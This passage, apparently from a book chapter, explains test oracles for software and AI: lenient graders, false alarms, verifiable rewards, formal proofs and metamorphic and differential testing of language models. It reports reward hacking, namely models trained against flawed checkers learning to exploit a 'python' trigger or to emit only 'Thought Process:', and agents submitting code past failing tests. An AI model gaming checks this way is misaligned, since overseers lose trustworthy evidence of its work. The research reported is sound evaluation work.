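A grader for an AI system can also give a pass for doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues describe an airline benchmark, part of τ-bench, that includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the rules. The agent should recognise this and refuse. But an agent that always gave an empty reply also left the booking unchanged, so the grader passed it. The empty agent scored 38 percent on the benchmark, against 35 percent for an agent built on the language model GPT-4o. The final booking was correct, but it was no evidence that the agent understood the ticket rules.

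A grader can also time out, lose a file or fail to read an answer in an unexpected format. If the code counts everything as a pass unless it finds an explicit failure, each of these breakdowns raises the score. *StructureClaw* (2026), which tests agents on structural engineering tasks, records such cases as "unavailable" and counts them as not passed. Some correct outputs will then fail, but developers will have a reason to look at them.

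### The case against false alarms

A stricter oracle can miss fewer faults, which do their damage unseen, but it can also raise more false alarms. Vahabzadeh and colleagues note that after a false alarm, a programmer may spend a lot of time looking for a fault in the program before finding that it is in the test.

A false positive does more harm if the programmer trusts the test result. A tester who has the leap-year rule wrong will report a fault in a correct `isLeapYear`, and the programmer who "fixes" it will introduce a real fault. The test then passes, so nothing prompts anyone to check the function again.

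False alarms also distort comparisons between AI systems. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14.9 percent of the tasks counted as failures although the agent had carried them out correctly. These tasks required an action but no answer. The agent ended them with a report, and the grader automatically failed any task with an unneeded answer, a rule the instructions had not made clear. With a clearer description, only one of 1,251 agents made the mistake. Someone who looked only at the scores might have tried to build a more capable agent instead of fixing the instructions.

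Reviewers may also stop paying attention. If the system in the 10,000-test example improves until only 50 outputs are wrong, the same oracle catches 30 of them and raises 199 false alarms. A reviewer who opens a failure now finds a real fault 13 percent of the time, down from 61 percent. After a week of this, many reviewers would start closing failures without reading them, and the 30 real faults would go unnoticed even though the oracle had caught them.

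Agents sometimes submit code despite a warning. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* examined a sample of 300 failed submissions. In at least 43 of them, a test that later caused the submission to fail had already been listed by name in the agent's own test results, and it was still failing the last time it appeared there.

A tester who is tired of false alarms may loosen the oracle. Jahangirova and colleagues warn that an apparent false alarm can point to a real fault in the program, and that changing the oracle then leaves it unable to detect that fault. The developers they tested could tell whether an assertion had either kind of error only 29 percent of the time.

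### When the test is also the reward

Developers also use tests to train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several answers to a problem and a checker passes or fails each one. Training then makes answers like those that passed more likely. A missed fault therefore makes the model more likely to give similar faulty answers, whereas during an evaluation it only makes the score wrong.

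If the checker's errors are random, a simple calculation predicts their effect. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − a, where a is again the false-alarm rate. A wrong answer earns it with probability b, the share of wrong answers that pass. The advantage of being right is the difference,

J = 1 − a − b

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model improves if J is above zero, does not improve if J is zero, and gets worse if J is below zero, because wrong answers then earn the reward more often than right ones. As long as J is positive, the errors mainly affect how fast the model learns. The oracle from the example of 10,000 tests has J = 1 − 0.02 − 0.40 = 0.58, so in theory a model could still learn from it.

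Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that one model improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark even though the checker reversed its verdict on 40 percent of the training questions. With correct verdicts, the model reached 75.9 percent. But another model collapsed when only 30 percent of the verdicts were reversed. In programming experiments, missed faults also did more harm than false alarms at the same J.

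The theory fails when the model can learn what makes the checker err. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that the survey cites, a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". A model trained with it solved 0.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a correct checker. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another case, a judge model tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94 percent of the outputs from a model trained against it consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

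These checkers were easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined the more ordinary case of a test suite that is too small. Zhang trained copies of a small programming model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding some based on the original tests, about three per task, and others based on a separate set of about 105 per task. A wrong program that passes the original tests passes them every time, so the error never averages out.

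The small suite inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points. About half of the undeserved passes went to code that was wrong. In the rest, the two suites disagreed about code that was not clearly wrong. On new tasks, the models trained on the larger suite scored only 0.2 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and the share of undeserved passes did not grow during training, so the small suite rewarded existing errors without training the model to produce more of them.

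That is reassuring about small models and short training runs, since Zhang's models had at most about 1.5 billion weights and trained for 400 steps. A checker can reward a mistake only if the model produces it, and Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to find a checker's flaw cannot exploit it. Zhang's experiment does not show whether a stronger model would find more of the programs that three tests wrongly accept.

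## When does an exact check of the output exist?

The checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" was easy to fix, because anyone can calculate the right answer to an arithmetic problem and compare it with the output. Most tasks given to machine-learning systems don't allow this, but a tester can sometimes still get close to a perfect oracle. This can happen when the tester built the problem from its answer, when an answer is easy to check once found, when another method can compute the answer exactly, or when the answer comes with a proof that a computer can check.

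### Problems built from their answers

To test whether a language model can find a detail in a long document, a tester can plant one. Suppose the tester adds the sentence "The key to the archive is in the blue teapot" to a 300-page company report and asks the model where the key is. The tester knows the answer without reading the report. The same trick works in mathematics. A tester who wants two equations with a known solution picks the solution first, say x = 7 and y = 3, and then works out the right-hand sides:

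2x + y = 17

x − y = 4

A short program can produce thousands of these problems, each with its reference answer.

The tester still has to make sure that the planted answer is the only correct one. If a tester starts from x = 3, writes the problem x² = 9, and stores 3 as the reference answer, a model that answers −3 will be marked wrong even though −3 is also correct. Similarly, the company report may mention a second archive with its own key, which could also be a correct answer.

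Planted problems also tend to be easy. In 1982, Weyuker described testers who trust a program after running it on simplified data with known answers, and warned that complicated cases are often the most prone to error. The teapot sentence is a simple case because it looks out of place in a company report and answers the question by itself. A model that finds it may still miss a debt that the report mentions only in two footnotes and a table. The tester can plant harder facts, but has to guess which difficulties real documents contain.

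### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose a program has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Someone doing this by hand could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the prime numbers, and would succeed at the 23rd prime, which is 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication:

83 × 97 = 7,760 + 291 = 8,051

A tester can check a program's factorization of a number without knowing the factors beforehand or understanding how the program found them. The gap in effort between finding the factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number, and RSA encryption depends on this gap. A sudoku and a school timetable in which no teacher may be in two rooms at once are also easier to check than to solve.

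An exact check has to cover every requirement. If a program is asked to factor 8,051, a checker that only multiplies the factors would accept 1 × 8,051, which takes no factoring. If the program wrongly reports that 8,051 is prime, it gives no factors to multiply, so the tester has to search for them or ask for other evidence. Similarly, adding up the distances along a delivery route can show that it is under 500 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest.

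Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes a similar distinction for software. Someone who reports a bug claims that a program fails on at least one input, and others can confirm this by running the program on that input. The claim that a program always works covers every input, but unit tests, which developers often use to grade code written by AI, try only some of them.

### Exact values from a model checker

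People sometimes use a language model to explain why another AI system chose an action. The explanation may sound convincing and still be wrong, and usually nobody can calculate what a correct one would have to contain. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests language models in small artificial worlds where this calculation is possible. Each world has a complete description of its possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of every result. A program called a model checker works through all these states and calculates, for example, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal.

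One of the worlds is a slippery grid with holes in it. An invented corner of such a grid shows why the calculation is useful. The goal is immediately to the right, a hole is immediately below, and there are walls above and to the left. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is and tries again, with no time limit. Let p be the probability that it eventually reaches the goal. If it always tries to move right, then

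p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so p = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89

because one time in ten it slips into the hole. If it always tries to move up, it can only hit a wall or slip right into the goal, so

p = 0.1 + 0.9p, so p = 1

The best action is to walk into the wall, but a language model might write that the agent should move right because the goal is there, and a human judge could easily agree.

Gross and Spieker tested three language models on seven worlds, including a river-crossing puzzle, a factory schedule and a dam. They asked about the facts that any explanation would depend on, such as which action is best, how likely success is and which of two states is safer. They asked at most 20 questions of each kind per world, favoured hard ones, and graded the answers against the model checker's results. The average scores were 0.85 for Qwen3.5, 0.70 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.43 for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, compared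 with 0.51 for random guessing. On randomly chosen questions, Gemma 3 1B did about as well as guessing.

The scores are less precise than the exact reference values suggest. According to the paper, an estimated probability counts as correct only if it equals the model checker's value. A random guess would almost never match it, yet random guessing scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on these questions, so the grading must have given credit for near misses. In four of the seven worlds, every score for picking the safer of two states was exactly 0 or 1, even for random guessing. This suggests that each of those worlds had very few such questions, perhaps only one, yet the category counted as much towards the average as any other.

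The results also varied widely between worlds. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing, an old puzzle that was probably in its training data, and 0.59 on the factory schedule. Gross and Spieker suggest that scores like these indicate how much to trust the same models where no oracle exists. That seems fair for low scores, since a model that gets a small world wrong is unlikely to do better on a large one. High scores are weaker evidence, because the worlds had to be small enough for the model checker to analyse completely, and because a model can get the facts about a world right and still give the wrong reason for a particular system's action.

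### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean and Rocq are languages for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that this suits language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to read the proof to accept the result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days.

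A proof can also be about a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with the company Theorem that proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests for these libraries. For each test, the researchers turned the expected outcome into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and Rocq checked it.

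This is the same implicit oracle that ordinary fuzzing uses, but a fuzzer tries inputs one at a time, whereas the proof covers every input up to the size limit. That difference mattered in practice. According to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions, and the 123 libraries may still have other bugs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, not everything the libraries can do, and that they assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors that few personal computers use.

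### What a proof leaves open

An isLeapYear function that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong, but it never crashes, and a proof that it never crashes would be valid. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls faults like this logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, but rarely in a way that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to state the rule. If that person misunderstands it in the same way as the programmer, Claude could prove that the program returns true exactly when the year is divisible by 4, and the proof assistant Rocq would accept the proof.

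Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but others have had the same experience. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people had to compare the definitions and theorem statements with the original paper by hand, and preparing these for review took more human effort than anything else.

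Language models can write the statements too, but someone has to judge whether they are right. According to a research summary on the website ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of a set of programming problems, while a stricter automatic comparison accepted 81.3 percent. A proof checker can't determine which figure is closer to the truth, because its input doesn't include what the author of a problem meant.

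A machine-checked proof leaves a reviewer much less to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines describing the properties and the behaviour of the processor. The proof checker verifies the 6.5 million lines, so a reviewer needs to read only the 26,000, where an error could make the proof worthless.

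Bugs in verified software often lie in parts that the proof does not cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million runs of a program with a machine-checked proof. The runs revealed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did reveal two bugs in places the proof did not cover, one of them in the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run. Readers of an announcement may not see what a proof leaves out. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the system had a bug even though the proofs established strong properties for certain parts of it.

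The checker can be faulty too. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, and tests it and another checker on about 64 million altered proofs. The tests found five bugs in the other checker, while Keel never crashed or made a memory error. Its developers had already proved that Keel accepts only valid proofs, but that proof relied on assumptions about how the compiled program behaves on a real machine, and the experiment could test those assumptions.

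### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Exact checks take little effort and are hard to dispute, so people who build AI benchmarks prefer tasks that have them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this preference gives a misleading picture of progress. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main concern is the forecast that AI will soon automate AI research, since most evaluations of that prospect use verifiable tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

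A plausible reason for such a gap is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a checker can reward correct code or mathematics millions of times. Nobody can do that for the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Recent results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fit this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving rapidly at some tasks but remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

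These results are better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would require giving successive models the same open-ended tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. The effect of lacking an exact check is also hard to isolate, because a research project is both longer and more open-ended than a typical benchmark problem, and an agent might fail at it for either reason. In addition, people judge the open-ended work, and their standards may differ or change.

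The boundary between the two kinds of task can also move. Proving that a large library never crashes used to take experts years, so almost nobody tried, but now a language model can do it. Keles expects this shift to go much further for databases than for the parts of a program that people see and touch. Keles makes a comparison with a car, where engineers can specify what the engine must do but have no formula for a good seat.

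## What relations between outputs can be tested when the correct output is unknown?

A tester can find errors in a program that plans delivery routes, even though adding up the distances along a route does not show whether it is the shortest. If every road is open in both directions, the shortest route from the depot to a customer must be exactly as long as the shortest route back. If the program gives 480 kilometres for one and 465 for the other, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the right distance is.

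A metamorphic relation states how the outputs for two or more related inputs must relate if the program is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the idea in *Metamorphic Testing*, with route-finding as one of their examples. They noticed that programmers usually do nothing more with a test that passes. They proposed assuming that the program still has a fault and using the passing test to design another test that might reveal it.

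Another of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Given 25, it correctly returns sixth place. Such programs sometimes skip an entry when they split the list, so Chen and colleagues then look up the two neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place. This one skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list, so it fails both tests.

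### One relation, step by step

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide the method into four steps. For a program that computes sines, they could look like this:

1. Choose a source input. Any angle will do, for example 42°.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input. Since sin(180° − x) = sin x for every angle x, the follow-up input is 138°.
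3. Run the program on both inputs.
4. Check the relation. The two outputs must be equal, apart from rounding.

In the first chapter, a program that used only two terms of the sine series returned 0.6674 for 42°, which was close enough to the true value to pass a check of upper and lower bounds. For 138° the same program returns 0.0798. The two outputs should be equal, so the test fails, and the tester doesn't need to know that the correct value for both angles is 0.6691.

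Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the program, x₁ to xₙ are two or more inputs, R_i is the relation between the inputs, and R_o is the one between the outputs. In the sine example, with angles in radians, R_i is x₂ = π − x₁ and R_o is f(x₂) = f(x₁). The tester constructs the inputs so that R_i is true. If R_o is false, the program is incorrect. Zheng and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, in which the follow-up input may also depend on the first output, as in the list example.

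A tester can state a relation once and apply it to any number of inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, considers this the method's key economic advantage, because nobody can afford to label millions of examples by hand.

### Wrong programs that satisfy a relation

Suppose a program multiplies every sine by 0.9 by mistake. It returns 0.6022 for 42° and 0.6022 for 138°, so the test passes. It passes at every other angle too, because

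0.9 sin(π − x) = 0.9 sin x

But the output is wrong at every angle except the multiples of 180°, where the sine is zero. A relation that only requires two outputs to be equal can't reveal a fault that changes both in the same way. A program that returned 0 for every angle would also satisfy such a relation.

The identity sin²x + cos²x = 1 does reveal the fault, as long as the program's cosine is right. At 42° the two squares add up to about 0.915. Weyuker warned that this check can miss the fault if the program derives its cosine from its sine. If it uses the formula cos x = √(1 − sin²x), it returns 0.7983 for the cosine of 42° instead of 0.7431, and the squares add up to 1 because the formula forces them to. If the program instead computes the cosine as sin(90° − x), both values are 10 percent too small, the squares add up to 0.81, and the test reveals the fault. Whether the identity works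 as a test therefore depends on how the program computes its cosine, and the tester may never have seen that code.

In *Re: floating point accuracy, was Compiler bugs*, a post to an online discussion group, a programmer recalls that a computer vendor released a mathematics library with the sine and cosine routines swapped. The vendor had tested both over large ranges, but only with the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1, which still holds when the two are swapped. Its many scientific customers did not notice for quite some time. The relation sin(π − x) = sin x would have exposed the mistake at once, because cos(π − x) is −cos x.

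A tester can also look for a relation that is harder to satisfy by accident. For any angle,

sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³x

The program with the factor of 0.9 returns 0.45 for 30° and 0.9 for 90°. The right-hand side is 3 × 0.45 − 4 × 0.45³ = 0.9855, not 0.9, so this relation reveals the fault without using a cosine.

*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) recommends relations that make the program do different work for the two inputs. Reversing a route is a good test of a program that searches outward from the starting point, because the program then has to explore the map from the other end. If the program already searches from both ends at once, reversing the route may change little of the work it does.

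### Shuffled data and other relations for machine learning

Murphy, Kaiser, Hu and Wu applied the method to machine learning in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). They listed six changes to the input whose effect a tester can often predict: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the data, reversing its order, adding an item and removing one. In *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs*, Murphy and Kaiser illustrated these with a function that adds up n numbers. Adding c to every number must increase the sum by nc, multiplying every number by c must multiply the sum by c, and shuffling the numbers must leave the sum unchanged.

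Shuffling the training data showed that SVM-Light departed from its algorithm, but only with some settings. Murphy and colleagues tried three kernels, which are formulas an SVM can use to separate examples. Shuffling produced different models with two of the kernels but never with the third, so a tester who tried only the third would have missed the problem.

The 2008 tests also covered PAYL, a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alert when a message is unusual. Testers cannot know in advance which messages should trigger an alert, because that depends on what the program has learned. But if such a program classifies a message by how often each byte value occurs in it, shuffling the bytes must not change the result. Murphy (2008), in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, reports that relations of this kind revealed two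 faults in PAYL, although the testers had no access to its source code. PAYL raised the wrong type of alert in one case and failed to raise a required alert in the other.

Murphy proposed continuing such tests after a program's release. Whenever a user runs the program, a hidden copy runs on a changed version of the input, and the two results are compared.

### Relations that only sound right

A relation that seems obvious can fail even when the program is correct. One such relation is that if a nearest-neighbour program chooses label A, deleting all the training examples labelled B should make no difference. The program classifies a new example by finding the training examples most similar to it and taking the most common label among them. Suppose it consults seven neighbours, of which three are labelled A, two B and two C, so it chooses A. After the deletion, the next two nearest examples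 replace the Bs. If both are labelled C, the program chooses C by four votes to three.

Xie and colleagues therefore separated the relations that a correct program must satisfy from those that its users would merely expect. They tested two classifiers in Weka, a popular collection of machine-learning programs, with randomly generated data. The nearest-neighbour classifier violated only relations that users would expect. The naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of each label, violated several that the researchers considered necessary.

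Some of these violations came from rounding errors. Another arose because Weka adds one to the count of every label, which gives even a label that never occurs in the training data some chance of being chosen. Xie and colleagues counted this as a defect and suggested making it optional. But statisticians often add one to such counts on purpose, to avoid giving rare events a probability of zero, and Weka's developers could reasonably reply that the relation should not have been on the list.

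The study also shows that testing relations can reveal faults that ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss. The researchers put a fault into the nearest-neighbour program that made it overwrite a running total instead of adding to it, so that only the last column counted towards similarity. On one set of artificial data, the faulty program misclassified only 1.55 percent of the examples, compared with 0.06 percent for the original. A developer who saw only the 1.55 percent would probably have been satisfied. However, rearranging the columns changed the faulty program's result in about 8 percent of the trials, when it should never have changed it.

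### A paraphrase must not change the label

Suppose a language model sorts hotel reviews into positive, neutral and negative. The source input is "I would happily stay here again", and the follow-up input is a paraphrase, "I'd be glad to come back to this hotel." The instructions to the model stay the same. The relation is

x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ ⇒ label(x₂) = label(x₁)

If the model labels the first review positive and the second neutral, at least one label is wrong, and nobody had to decide beforehand what the right label was. If it labels both negative, the test passes.

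To test relations like this, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that explicitly stated relations for language tasks. They collected 191 relations for 24 tasks from these papers and implemented 36 of the relations in a tool called LLMorph. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which date from 2023 and 2024, on four tasks: answering questions about a given text, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

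In about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18 percent of the time on average. The rate was 14 percent for GPT-4, 18 percent for Llama and 21 percent for Hermes. The rate varied much more between relations, from almost zero to 80 percent. The relation the models violated most often required the answer to reverse when two names were swapped. For example, if the first person is the second's father, the second must be the first's child.

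Three researchers then checked a sample of the violations by hand. The paper gives the sample size as both 937 and 967. They judged 62 percent of the violations to be real faults and 38 percent to be false alarms. The sample included at most three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, however many that combination had produced, so the 62 percent may not hold for violations overall. Multiplying it by the 18 percent violation rate, which gives about 11 percent, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the true failure rate.

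### Where the false alarms come from

The most common cause was a bad transformation. One relation requires the answer to stay the same when the question contains a misspelling, but the tool turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" A model that fails to understand this is not necessarily faulty. In other cases, the relation required a different answer, but the change to the input was too small to call for one.

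Comparing outputs caused further false alarms. Labels are easy to compare, but free text can express the same answer in many ways. The researchers used a small language model to score how similar two answers were in meaning, and counted a score above 0.8 as a match. This method often did not match "unknown" with a longer statement to the same effect, which accounted for 31 percent of the false alarms in question answering. When asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" the next. Such pairs made up 24 percent of the false alarms in the task of naming relations.

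The comparison can also miss faults. Cho and colleagues set its cut-off points to keep 75 percent of the real violations in a trial, so it missed the other quarter. Terragni, who worked on the study, writes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle.

Relations between outputs are generally harder to specify for text than for mathematical functions. For a squaring function, the relation x² = (−x)² is exact, and there is only one way to change the sign of a number. A word can have several synonyms, and even a careful replacement may be valid for one task and invalid for another. Zheng and colleagues give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should leave the label positive. But if the model rates sentiment on a numerical scale, "excellent" should get a higher score than "good", so a test that required equal scores would fail a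 correct model.

Earlier studies of language software reported false-alarm rates from 0 to 57 percent, so 38 percent is not unusual. Newer models may produce better paraphrases, but a substituted word still won't mean exactly the same thing as the original.

### Violation or chance?

According to Zheng and colleagues, a language model's answers can vary between runs even when it always chooses the most probable next word, because of differences in software and hardware. A single comparison can therefore fail by chance. Suppose a model labels a review positive with probability 0.9 and negative otherwise, and treats its paraphrase in exactly the same way. Two independent runs will disagree with probability

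2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

This is also the average failure rate in the study, so the violations might have been due to chance. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. If every test had been like the example, only about 1 percent would have failed in six or more of the ten runs, but 62 percent did, and 28 percent failed every time. Chance may still explain many of the others.

Repeating a test does not show that the relation was valid. Among the hand-checked violations, 46 percent of the false alarms caused by bad transformations failed in all ten runs, compared with 21 percent of the real faults. A misspelling that makes a question unintelligible does so in every run. False alarms caused by comparing outputs were less persistent, because the model often worded its answer differently the next time.

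A tester can check one pair of inputs more reliably by running each several times and comparing how often the model gives a particular output. Suppose the model labels the original review positive in 18 of 20 runs and the paraphrase positive in 9 of 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the paraphrase had no effect. That probability is about 0.006 here, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

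A tester who checks many pairs needs a stricter standard. Among 10,000 pairs that the model treats identically, up to 100 would have a probability below 0.01 by chance. With enough runs, the test will also detect differences that are real but unimportant, such as a model labeling one review positive 90 percent of the time and its paraphrase 89 percent of the time. The tester has to decide in advance how large a difference matters. Murphy's design for testing released programs similarly lets the tester specify a range of acceptable outputs when a program's results vary.

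False alarms matter less when the tester compares two versions of a system. Terragni suggests running the same relations whenever the model or its instructions change, and watching the failure rate. If the tester reuses the transformed inputs, a garbled question appears in both runs and is likely to affect both rates similarly. With 1,000 separate tests per version and a failure rate of 18 percent, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. A rise to 19 percent could easily be chance, but a rise to 23 percent would be worth investigating.

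### When the relation holds but the answer is wrong

A violation proves that something is wrong if the relation must hold between correct outputs, the inputs are related as intended, the comparison is exact, and chance cannot explain the violation. It does not show which output is wrong, and both may be. In the sine test, the program that used two terms of the series returned the wrong sine for both angles.

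A satisfied relation is much weaker evidence. Cho and colleagues used source inputs that already had labels, so they could compare the verdicts of the relations with the labels. The figures are rounded shares of all tests:

| | Relation satisfied | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Original answer matches the label** | 53% | 11% |
| **Original answer does not match** | 27% | 10% |

The 11 percent includes faults that the labels could not reveal, because the model got the original input right and only the changed one wrong. But when the original answer did not match its label, the relation still held in 27 of 37 cases (73 percent). Some of those answers may have been acceptable alternatives missing from the label. That is less likely for sentiment, where answers are easy to compare, yet the share there was 72 percent. A model that gets a sentence wrong will often get its paraphrase wrong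 in the same way.

Most of the 191 relations require the output to stay the same. A model that labelled every review positive would satisfy all of these that apply to sentiment labels. A tester can expose it with a relation that requires the output to change, for example when "The room was clean" becomes "The room was not clean". But a set of relations can include both kinds and still miss a fault. Xie and colleagues made 50 faulty versions of the two Weka classifiers, and their relations exposed 39 of them. Of the remaining 11, seven had faults that had no effect in these tests, and the other four satisfied every relation on every input.

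## Can a second program or another AI model serve as the oracle?

A program that makes the same mistake twice can still satisfy a metamorphic relation. A second program, written by another programmer from the same specification, may not make that mistake. In 1981, Davis and Weyuker proposed using such a program as a "pseudo-oracle". The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for the cause of any difference in their outputs. The pseudo-oracle can be slow and simple, because only the tester will use it.

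Suppose two programmers each write `isLeapYear`, and only one of them knows the rule about centuries. The programs return different values for 1900, so even a tester who doesn't know the rule can tell that one of them is wrong. If neither programmer knows the rule, both programs wrongly return true and the test passes.

### When two programs disagree

A disagreement doesn't always mean the tested program is faulty. The pseudo-oracle may be wrong, two correct programs may round a number differently, or the input may be one that neither program has to handle.

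Invalid inputs can cause serious problems when a program supplies the expected outputs, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*. They had small language models write tests for programming-contest problems and took the expected outputs from one program that the contest had accepted as correct. If a problem allows only positive numbers and a test supplies −5, correct programs may return different values. When a faulty program's output differs from the accepted program's, the test seems to have caught the fault, but a correct program could fail it too.

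On 114 problems, making small automatic changes to the test inputs seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by about 12 percentage points. The gain fell to about 2 points when the researchers kept only the tests on which two other accepted programs confirmed the first accepted program's output. Two doctoral students examined 300 disputed inputs and agreed that about 94 percent were invalid and about 4 percent were valid. In the valid cases, at least one accepted program was probably faulty.

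### Neural networks as each other's oracle

Differential testing applies the same idea to programs that already exist. It suits neural networks because developers often have several that do the same job. DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues presented in 2017, starts with an image that several networks classify alike and alters it until one of them gives a different answer, so nobody has to label the altered image. The tool also tries to activate idle parts of a network, and its developers used "neuron coverage" to measure how much of the network the tests activated.

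Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, describe several methods related to this one. One takes a majority vote among different implementations. Another compares a network's final answer with answers derived from its inner layers.

All these methods draw their knowledge from the training data. If a collection of road photographs contains no snow, three networks trained on it may misread a snowy road in the same way, so their agreement would not be evidence that they are right. Guerriero and colleagues therefore added rules from experts in the field where the network will be used.

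### Two models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 10 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, the same rate as on the rest. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, the second might instead be wrong on 60 percent of the questions the first gets wrong.

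| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 810 | 860 |
| **Only the first wrong** | 90 | 40 |
| **Only the second wrong** | 90 | 40 |
| **Both wrong** | 10 | 60 |

When two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers can't reveal the error. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the comparison misses 10 of the first model's errors, and 10 of the 820 answers they agree on, or 1.2 percent, are wrong. If they share 60 errors, the comparison misses all 60, and 6.5 percent of the 920 answers they agree on are wrong.

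A tester without labels sees only how often the models agree, which is 82 percent of the time in the first case and 92 percent in the second. The second pair therefore looks more reliable and leaves fewer disagreements to investigate, even though its models are worse at catching each other's errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this overlap. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

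Pr[both wrong] = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. In the example, 0.06 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so ρ is about 0.56.

Higher accuracy can partly make up for a lack of independence. If each model were wrong on only 2 percent of the questions, with the same 60 percent overlap, 1.2 percent of the agreed answers would be wrong. That is the same rate as for the independent pair, although the comparison would still miss 60 percent of the first model's errors.

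### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

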